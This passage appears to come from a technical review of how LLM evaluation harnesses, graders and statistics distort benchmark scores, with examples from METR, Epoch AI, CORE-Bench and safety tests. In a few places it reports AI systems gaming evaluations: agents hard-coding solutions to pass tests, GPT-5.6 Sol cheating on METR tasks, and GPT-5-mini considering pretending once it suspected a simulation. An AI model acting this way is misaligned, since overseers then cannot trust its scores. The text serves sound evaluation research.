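The loop in that case compared prompts by mean absolute error, the average distance from the human scores. A constant in the middle of the scale is hard to beat on this measure because it is never very far from the right score. Suppose people rate three pieces of code 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 2, 1 and 1 points, an average of 1.33. Giving every piece a 3 is off by 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67, although it contains no information about which piece is best. The paper argues that an automated loop makes such faults more dangerous because it keeps any change that improves the score, and so tends to find them. Reporting the number of defaults would have exposed this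 fault.

*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), a study of how groups of models reach agreement, is more open about its defaults. When a model's reply remained unreadable after retries, the software carried forward its previous estimate, so a failed request looks like an unchanged estimate. The study reports how often this happened, up to 37.87% of the time in one trial. It excludes these values from its main summaries and checks that including them would not change the main classifications.

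### When the judge's own output is unreadable

A harness that uses a language model as a judge also has to extract the judge's verdict, and how often this fails varies widely. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models and could not read 5.8% of them. For the smallest model, the figure was 23%. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Gemini-Flash returned malformed output for 153 of 735 comparisons (21%), while the other three judges had no such failures.

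Software that forces a judge's output into a fixed structure can remove most of these failures. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), only about 76% of one judge's verdicts were readable. After the researchers started using such software, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge. They also stopped any rerun in which more than 1% of the verdicts were unreadable.

Unreadable verdicts sometimes make little difference. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* counted them all as positive, then all as negative, and then dropped them. Across these three treatments, the error rate changed by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for five of the seven judges, and by at most 0.061 for the other two.

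Correctly formatted output can still lack a usable verdict. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found judges that returned output in the correct format but with empty fields. A harness that checks only the format would count these outputs as successes.

The harness can also misread a clear verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge graded a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run produced 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect", which gave the model an initial accuracy of 100%. The parser had searched for "correct" without checking for whole words, so it also matched "incorrect". Only the implausible result revealed the bug. The researchers had stored the replies, so they could fix the parser and grade them again without rerunning the model.

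Refusals need their own category. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether judges give the same verdict when someone rewords their instructions. If refusal counted as a verdict, a judge that refused every request would look perfectly consistent. *JudgeSense* therefore measures consistency only where both wordings produced a verdict, and reports refusals separately.

### Should format errors count against the model?

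Some researchers count a badly formatted answer as the model's mistake. *FireBench* (2026) tests models for business use, where another program often has to process the output and a correct answer in the wrong format may be useless. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, also treats failure to follow a format as a limitation of the model, but tracks these failures to make sure they do not explain its main results.

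Others object that this mixes two abilities. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format matters, but argue that it should not affect a score for knowledge or mathematics. The technical report for the language model *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) would leave minor differences, such as bold type, to dedicated tests of instruction following. The report found that regular expressions ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, while human graders reversed the order. Berriche and colleagues checked all eight of their cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none was meant to test formatting.

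Misread answers still affect the scores of leading models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on linguistics olympiad problems, compares answers with the key line by line, so one missing line can cause all the later answers to be marked wrong. Lightly cleaning up the replies raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

Whether formatting errors should count depends on what the score is supposed to measure. They should count if a program needs the output in an exact format. If the score claims to measure mathematics or linguistics, the case for counting them is weak, and *FireBench*'s own results weaken it further. GPT-4.1 and a large Qwen model always followed the instruction to put an answer in a standard mathematical box. When the test changed the box's curly brackets to square ones, GPT-4.1 succeeded only 53% of the time and the Qwen model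 73%. A maths test that enforced the second format would have penalised both models heavily for an arbitrary choice by its designers.

Evaluators can avoid the choice by reporting both results. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) records separately whether a reply follows the required format and whether its content can be scored. Of 70 runs, 47 followed the format completely, but 67 had content that could be scored. *HumanPhys* (2026), a test of visual perception, publishes the share of unreadable replies for each model and task. Two models scored only 3.53 and 5.76 at tracing a movement, mainly because 93.5% and 88.5% of their replies were not the required lists of numbers. On the numerical and multiple-choice tasks, every reply was readable, so formatting cannot explain the low scores there.

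## Runs that test the wrong thing: settings, templates and cached responses

A harness can read and grade every reply correctly and still produce a misleading score if the replies came from a different model, setting or date than the one reported. Checks on individual replies often miss this because each reply can look normal.

### GPT-5 "high" that ran as "medium"

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, lets users choose how much it reasons before answering, from "minimal" to "high". Epoch AI lists the medium and high settings as separate entries in its results. According to Aigazine's report of Epoch's announcement, Epoch found a bug in its own code that had been running "high" as "medium", so both entries had measured the medium setting.

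Epoch's early scores fit this explanation. AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025) lists them as they stood two days after the release. The medium setting scored 87.2% and the high setting 86.6% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style maths problems, and both scored 24.8% on FrontierMath. But a near tie was plausible enough not to raise suspicion. Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests models independently, also found that moving from medium to high brought less improvement than moving between the lower settings.

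Token counts would have been a better clue than the scores. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at high reasoning effort as at minimal. High should use more than medium too, so two entries with similar token counts would have been suspicious even though their scores were believable. Epoch AI publishes logs with token counts for many of its runs, which makes this comparison easy.

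After the fix, high scored slightly better than medium, but both still had about 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI explains that the scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test. According to a reply under the announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 on medium. Of the two GPT-5 scores, therefore, only high's is a measurement. If the bug had affected the medium runs instead, it would have shifted one of the scale's two fixed points and changed other models' scores too.

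Aigazine concludes that developers can probably use the medium setting without losing capability. The index supports this only weakly, because a combined score can hide a gain on the hardest tasks. The bug did little damage because the two settings happened to perform similarly. If the same mistake had involved the minimal and high settings, it would have hidden what Artificial Analysis calls substantial gains.

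### Settings lost on the way to the model

A setting often passes through several programs between the harness and the model, and any of them can drop it. While comparing model providers, Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers. Epoch's code sent the correct reasoning level, but OpenRouter did not pass it on correctly to one of those companies, Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

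If the evaluator leaves a setting unspecified, the harness uses its default, and defaults differ. For GPQA-Diamond, the default temperature is 0 in EleutherAI's harness for models accessed over the internet, 0.5 in one of OpenAI's libraries and 1.0 in another. These differences may have little effect on scores. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for GPT-OSS, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

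CyberMetric, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, has a similar difference between its paper and its released script. The paper specifies sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the more likely candidates. It sets a temperature of 1.0 and limits the choice to the 50 most likely tokens, and further to those that together make up 90% of the probability. The script effectively uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. When Berriche and colleagues ran Primus-Merged both ways, its scores differed by 40 percentage points, and 274 of the 500 answers changed between right and wrong.

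These two figures also show how one-sided the change was. A gap of 40 points on 500 questions is a net difference of 200 answers. If x answers were right only under the better setting and y only under the worse one, then

x + y = 274 and x − y = 200

which gives x = 237 and y = 37. Two sampled runs would also disagree on some questions by chance, but those changes would mostly cancel out and could not produce a net difference of 200. Berriche and colleagues attribute the gap largely to how well the model kept to the answer format, not to what it knew.

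They recommend specifying such settings in the code that runs the benchmark instead of only describing them in the paper. That would have prevented the CyberMetric mismatch but not Epoch's bug, which was in the code itself. A record of each request as it leaves the harness would expose a bug like Epoch's, but not a setting that an intermediary drops later. To find a dropped setting, evaluators have to check the model's behaviour, such as its token use.

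The interface a harness uses to reach a model can affect scores as much as the settings do. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, so a harness can use the same code for many models, but some providers support only part of their features in that format. Epoch notes that MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% from its newer interface on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

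A provider can also add information that the harness never sent. In *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulations, describes one set in August 2026. OpenAI's service had given the model the real date, which was in September 2025. GPT-5-mini's output mentioned the conflict and included a question about whether to pretend. Andon Labs worries that models behave differently once they detect that they are in a simulation. The output doesn't show how much the model's score changed.

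### Templates that derail some models

CyberMetric's prompt contains a literal placeholder to show models where the answer should go. Six of the ten audited models handled it correctly. Of the other four, Foundation-Sec and Primus-Nemotron returned mostly empty replies, Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and Primus-Merged continued the instructions instead of answering. The median gap between these four models and their peers was 81.3 points, and the largest was 90.9. When Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder, all four gave valid replies again.

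A developer who tested the template on any of the other six models would have seen nothing wrong. Primus-Merged also had the 40-point gap between sampling and greedy decoding on this benchmark. The two problems may be connected, since both affected whether the model answered in the required format.

Some template problems still produce replies that the harness can read. On the multiple-choice questions in SECURE, another benchmark in the audit, Primus-Merged wrote explanations instead of just the answer letters. The extractor took the first answer letter it found in each explanation, and the model scored 48 points below its peers.

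SecEval's instructions are to select the correct answers, but some questions with several correct options are worded as if there were only one. Models that choose a single option get no credit, even if that option is correct. Among the eight models with readable replies, this happened on 10.1% to 33.0% of the 927 questions with several correct options.

The 33.0% figure is for Gemma-4 and amounts to about 306 questions, or 14% of the whole benchmark, so the contradiction can have lowered its score by at most 14 points. Its score rose from 9.5% to 78.3% with the standardized harness, so most of that difference must have other causes.

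Prompts can produce very different scores even when none of them contains a mistake. On an AthenaBench task about identifying attack techniques, scores differed by up to 40 points depending on whether the prompt gave no examples, gave a few, or asked the model to reason step by step. The extractor reads only the last line of the reply, so it skips techniques that the model names only in its reasoning. Readers can't tell which version of the prompt produced a score if the report names only the benchmark.

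### One cached answer counted five times

Calls to a model take time and cost money, so a harness may keep earlier replies in a cache. Before each call, the harness computes a key from the request. If the cache holds a reply under that key, the harness uses that reply instead of calling the model. An interrupted run can then resume without repeating earlier calls, but caching is safe only if the key includes everything that could change the reply.

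| Missing from the key | What the harness does | Likely symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Reports the old version's replies as the new one's | An update changes no answers |
| Temperature or reasoning level | Reuses replies from another setting | Two settings tie on every question |
| Full text of the prompt | Reuses replies to an old template | Repairing the template has no effect |
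| Repeat number | Counts one reply several times | Repeats never differ |

The model version is easy to miss because a provider may keep the same name when it updates a model. A cache key that contains only the name will then match replies from before the update. Leaving out the reasoning level would produce an error much like Epoch's, except that GPT-5's high and medium entries would have exactly the same score on OTIS Mock AIME. Their scores differed by 0.6 points, so shared replies are an unlikely explanation for that bug.

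A missing repeat number matters when evaluators run each task several times. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try, and the evaluators want to know how often it succeeds at least once in five tries. The true figure is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

If the cache key omits the repeat number, the harness calls the model once and then copies the result four times. The agent then appears to succeed in all five tries or in none, so over many such tasks the harness reports about 30%.

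The bias reverses if the benchmark requires success on every try, as some reliability tests do. The true chance of five successes in a row is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, but the harness again reports 30%.

The average score per try is still about 30%, so it doesn't reveal the fault, but its error bar is too narrow. Five independent tries at each of 100 such tasks give 500 results and a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/500), or 2.0 percentage points. The faulty harness has only 100 independent results, so the standard error should be 4.6 points, but the harness will report 2.0 if it counts the copies as new data.

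The fault is visible in the repeats, because the spread between their scores is exactly zero. Identical results on one task are weak evidence, since five independent tries would all succeed or all fail 17% of the time. With ten such tasks, the chance of this happening on all ten is about 1 in 50 million. Real benchmarks include tasks that a model nearly always or never solves, so comparing replies is safer than comparing scores. Long replies sampled at a temperature well above 0 should almost never match word for word. At a temperature of 0, matching replies are normal and don't show that the harness used a cache.

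### Faults in the service behind the model

Connections to remote models accounted for 48.5% of the issues with preparing a model in the bug reports and requests that Zhao and colleagues classified. Their examples are failed logins, changed addresses and usage limits, which usually produce an error message. But a server can also return normal-looking text from a model that is not working properly. A harness that works correctly will then measure the faulty service and report the result under the model's name.

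In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three such bugs, which had overlapped in August and early September (summarised in InfoQ, 2025). One sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted some of the text the models generated. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

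The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. It disrupted a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely next tokens, and affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Errors depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before and after, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

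Anthropic normally checks its service with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases changes to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly, it says, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If the model produces a wrong token while reasoning and then corrects itself, a benchmark that grades only the final answer will count the reply as right.

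Averaging can also hide a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose 16% of the requests in a run reach faulty servers, and accuracy on those requests is 10 points lower. The overall score then falls by only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points. For a model that scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so one run could not reliably detect the drop.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, Winsome Marketing reports. It planned more sensitive tests to separate working systems from broken ones, and continuous tests on the servers customers use. Outside evaluators cannot inspect those servers, but they can follow Berriche and colleagues' advice to publish the exact model identifier and the time of each run. Readers could then see, for example, that a test of Sonnet 4 took place on August 31 and treat its score with caution.

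### How much computing power the agent gets

Scores on agentic coding benchmarks also depend on the machine the agent works on. The agent writes code, installs software and runs tests there, so a shortage of memory or processor time can make it fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-equipped set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01), and it can exceed the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

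ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises the experiment, which compared six levels of resources. Raising resources to about three times the amount specified for a task mainly prevented spurious failures. Increases beyond that helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. The 6-point gap is between the extremes, so two laboratories with ordinary set-ups would probably differ by less.

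The threshold separates two kinds of effect. If an agent fails because its machine briefly runs out of memory, the score is too low, and more headroom corrects it. If a larger machine makes new solutions possible, both scores are correct but measure performance under different conditions, as scores with different token budgets do. Evaluators therefore need to report the resources and keep them the same for every model they compare.

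The Terminal-Bench team later used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous limits, then chose limits that did not change the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the token limit.

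## Errors in grading and in the statistics after it

Even when a harness records a model's answer correctly, the grader can grade it wrongly, or the calculation that turns grades into a published figure can be wrong. Both errors happen after the model has finished, so the stored answers are usually enough to correct the score.

### Three kinds of grader

Most graders compare an answer with a reference answer, run unit tests on it, or ask another model to judge it. Each method can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

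Grading against a reference fails if the reference is wrong or out of date, or if the comparison is too strict. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. On two tasks, the grader marked correct actions as wrong because of type errors (for example, a program treating the number 2 and the text "2" as different). On nine others, the expected actions conflicted with the written policy the agent had to follow, so an agent could fail by obeying the policy. References for questions about the live web also go out of date. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, more than half of the tasks changed in some way within a year.

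Unit tests run the submitted code and check its results. They reject correct code if they check details that the task never specified, or if they are flaky, meaning that the same code can pass on one run and fail on the next. They accept wrong code if they cover too few cases. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that passed by hard-coding solutions instead of solving the problem. They also cite a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Many of the maintainers' objections concerned readability or project conventions, which the tests were not meant to check, so the rejections do not necessarily show grading errors.

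A model judge can handle unexpected wording or methods, but it can also be too lenient. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the records of failed tau-bench runs and asked whether the benchmark was at fault. Their manual review had found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of those 25, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. Used as graders, the two models would have missed few faults, but they would have excused the agent on 12 and 9 tasks, respectively, in which the manual review found no fault. A separate review by Amazon researchers agreed with the manual labels on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so those labels are uncertain too.

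### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent installs the software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. In late November 2025, the benchmark's developers published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as its scaffold, and that the grader was rejecting some correct answers. The developers confirmed both findings that December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The task counts below follow from the percentages on their leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

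| Scaffold | Grading | Tasks passed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Agent | Original | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected | 42 of 44 | 95% |

The scaffold caused the rise from 42% to 78%. The developers built CORE-Agent to compare models under the same conditions, and each score describes Opus 4.5 with one set of tools. The effect varies by model. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, while Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks and has a standard error of about 7 points, so Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is too large to be explained by chance. The developers are unsure of the cause, but suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions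 helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

Only the rise from 78% to 95% corrects errors in the benchmark. The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks by hand and marked them all as correct. They also removed a ninth task, because the original paper's code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. Removing that task alone would have given 35 of 44, or 80%, so regrading accounts for most of the change. (With two failures left among 44 tasks, the agent passed 42, only seven more than before, so it had presumably already passed one of the eight.)

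The 95% score is not comparable with the rest of the leaderboard, because only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a manually checked score there. The same grading errors may also have lowered the 42% score, so the size of the scaffold effect under a correct grader is unknown.

### A tolerance of zero

One cause of the grading errors was the way the benchmark allowed for small variations in numerical answers. The developers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. The standard formula for three runs is

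mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the runs and 4.30 is the value from Student's t distribution for a sample of three. If the runs gave 84.1, 84.3 and 84.8, the grader would accept anything from 82.6 to 86.2.

If the code is deterministic, all three runs give the same number, so s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An answer that differs in the tenth decimal place because of how a computer rounds falls outside it. The grader was therefore strictest on the tasks whose results were most stable.

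The three runs measured repeatability, but an agent that reinstalls the software and runs it in a new environment tests reproducibility. A minimum tolerance, such as half a unit in the last digit the question asks for, would have prevented this failure.

The same formula can also be too lenient. In the example above, an agent that mistakenly arrived at 83.0 would pass. The developers recommend checking the unsolved tasks by hand, which finds correct answers that failed but not wrong answers that passed.

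### Why strong agents expose grading errors

The best agents scored about 20% when the developers built CORE-Bench, and the faults in grading were much less apparent then. A simple model shows why. Suppose that an agent can solve a share p of the tasks, and that the grader rejects every correct answer on a share g of them. If the faulty tasks are as hard as the rest,

observed score = p(1 − g)

With 8 faulty tasks out of 45, g is 18%. An agent that can solve 20% of the tasks scores 16%, and grading errors cause only about 4% of its failures. Someone who read a few of those failures would probably find only genuine ones. An agent that can solve 95% of the tasks scores 78%, and grading errors cause about three-quarters of its failures. Opus 4.5's results were similar, with eight of its ten failures disappearing after the corrections.

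Graders also reject correct solutions that the benchmark's designers did not expect, an error that affects only agents strong enough to reach a solution. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code often used a correct method slightly different from the intended one, and the grader rejected the result.

Even a very weak agent can expose some grading errors. For example, the developers mention that tau-bench once counted empty responses as successful. They also warn that fixing the grading makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare.

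### Turning verdicts into a time horizon

METR converts its verdicts into a 50% time horizon, which its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. To measure it, METR has skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts.

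Version 1.1 of the task suite, introduced in January 2026, has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

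80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.6.

Grading errors carry through to the time horizon. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks. The bug led to a "16% underestimation" of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They credit a 2025 METR post but do not say whether the 16% refers to the success rate or to the time horizon.

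A horizon 16% too short would be a small error given how uncertain these estimates are, but a success rate 16 percentage points too low would be a large one. If the true success rate at the reported horizon were 66% instead of 50%, then with a slope of 0.6 the true horizon would be (0.66/0.34)^(1/0.6), or about 3, times the reported one. The same passage weakly suggests percentage points, because it gives the CORE-Bench error as 17%, the difference between 95% and 78%. But METR's headline results are horizons, and its log of updates doesn't settle the matter because it has no entry for the bug.

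A deliberate choice about scoring can have an even larger effect. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

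### A penalty that flattened the curves

METR's statistical error was in fitting the curve. For each model, it chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, by maximizing

L = Σ w × [S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)]

over all tasks. S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, and w reduces the influence of large families of similar tasks. Until March 3, 2026, however, METR's code maximized

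10 × L − β²

The second term penalizes steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR describes this one as a mistake. It pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that long tasks are no harder than short ones.

The effect on the 50% horizon depends on where the data lie. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so METR must extend the curve from tasks the model usually completes. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and any fitted curve must pass through that point. A curve with a slope of 0.70 reaches 50% at 7.2 hours, while one with a slope of 0.63, which is 10% flatter, reaches it at 9.0 hours. Correcting the slope from 0.63 to 0.70 would therefore cut the horizon by 20%.

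For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon, so the bias reverses. If the model succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the steeper curve gives a horizon of 8.3 minutes and the flatter one 6.6 minutes.

The actual correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less. The penalty had also generally lowered 80% horizons, especially those of earlier models. METR's code still contains the penalty but now multiplies L by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the second term negligible.

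### How much the error mattered

The correction was small compared with the published uncertainty. METR (2026) put its error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, so for an estimate of 12 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 6 to 24. It advised readers not to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Those error bars could not have revealed the mistake, though. METR computes them by resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and fitting a new curve to each sample, and every curve contained the same penalty. The resulting bias lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly faster than it was. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or between five and six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

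After the correction, a METR researcher tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same data. Several changed the 50% horizon more than the mistake had.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the accidental penalty | Down by up to 20% |
| Use a different curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Use only private tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
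| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% |
| Adjust for noise in task lengths | Down about 30%, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is plausible |
| Drop the family weights or the shortest tasks | Less than 10% |

The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, one failure reduces L by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. Flattening the curve reduces these losses, so the fit has a flatter slope, which lengthens a strong model's horizon as the accidental penalty did. To test this, the researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

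The researcher tested several curves on task families left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. So pulling each model's slope towards the average could have improved the estimates, but the accidental penalty pulled the slopes towards zero.

A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and almost all of the difference came from five machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimization problems elsewhere, so its RE-Bench results may well be genuine.

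Task lengths are uncertain because they depend on how quickly a few people happened to work. The researcher estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded lengths are likely overestimates, which would raise the measured horizons of the most capable models.

Other adjustments raise the estimates. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected for any error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor, since it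 shifts the trend without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced such an error by using more skilled people for the harder tasks.

### The current task suite

The estimates for Opus 4.6 come from a task suite that has become too easy for newer models. Early in 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few longer tasks, the data no longer showed where a strong model's success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depended increasingly on the shape of the fitted curve.

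METR published an update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evidence on how well public models can do AI research and development in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

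METR also added more open-ended tasks, which are harder to grade automatically. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, which is a reason to be cautious about using models to judge tasks without a clear right answer.

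### When a published score changes

METR publishes a dated log of its corrections, and CORE-Bench's leaderboard shows the original and corrected scores side by side. OpenAI was less transparent when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that several scores had changed within hours.

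OpenAI attributed one of the changes to the reasoning level used in the test. On its internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, the score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and OpenAI said it was considering a return to 5.5%. Both scores may be accurate, but as with Epoch AI's GPT-5 bug, the label did not match the setting that produced the score.

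The scaffold made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark in the announcement. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created it, measured Astra at 63% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a more powerful one. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

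## When a harness failure looks like safety

When a harness loses a model's answers on a maths test, the score usually falls, which gives the developer a reason to look for the cause. On a safety test, the same fault can produce the result the developer hoped for, because an empty answer contains no lies or help with building a weapon.

### Which way each fault points

Whether a harness failure makes a model look safer or less safe depends on what the test measures. Dangerous capability tests measure whether a model could do things such as help someone make a biological weapon. Resistance tests use harmful requests, often disguised to get around the model's safety training (a "jailbreak"), and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get a harmful reply. Over-refusal tests use harmless requests that sound harmful. Honesty tests check, for example, whether a model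 goes along with a false claim in a question.

| Test | Empty output | Unreadable output | Judge error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | Safer, because the task counts as failed | Safer if a working solution counts as a failure | Safer if the judge rejects correct work, more dangerous if it accepts wrong work |
| Resistance to harmful requests | Safer if the judge looks for harmful content, more dangerous if it looks for a refusal | Safer if garbled text hides harmful content, more dangerous if it hides a refusal | Safer if the judge misses harmful content, more dangerous if it misses a refusal |
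| Refusal of harmless requests | Overcautious if it counts as a refusal, otherwise more helpful | Overcautious if it counts as a refusal, otherwise more helpful | Overcautious if the judge takes a caveat for a refusal, more helpful if it misses a polite refusal |
| Honesty | Safer if the score counts lies, more dangerous if it counts honest answers | Safer if it hides a lie, more dangerous if it hides an honest answer | Safer if the judge misses a lie, more dangerous if it misses a hedged correction |

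If the harness drops unreadable replies instead of counting them, the error can go either way on all four tests.

Overcaution is not dangerous in itself, but a developer who wrongly believes that a model is overcautious may loosen its safeguards. Over-refusal tests are also a useful check on resistance tests. If a harness receives only empty replies and counts them as refusals, the model will seem to have resisted every harmful request, which looks like an excellent result. But it will also seem to have refused every harmless request, which is implausible and suggests that the harness is at fault. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak research, includes both kinds of test, while the four older toolboxes in its comparison include only resistance tests.

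### When no answer counts as a safe one

Some honesty tests deliberately score a non-answer above a wrong answer. When Anthropic tested the honesty of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, it subtracted wrong answers from right ones to discourage guessing. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on such a test and gets 40 right. Its net score is 40 − 60 = −20. If a fault then empties every reply and the grader marks them all as "uncertain", the score rises to 0.

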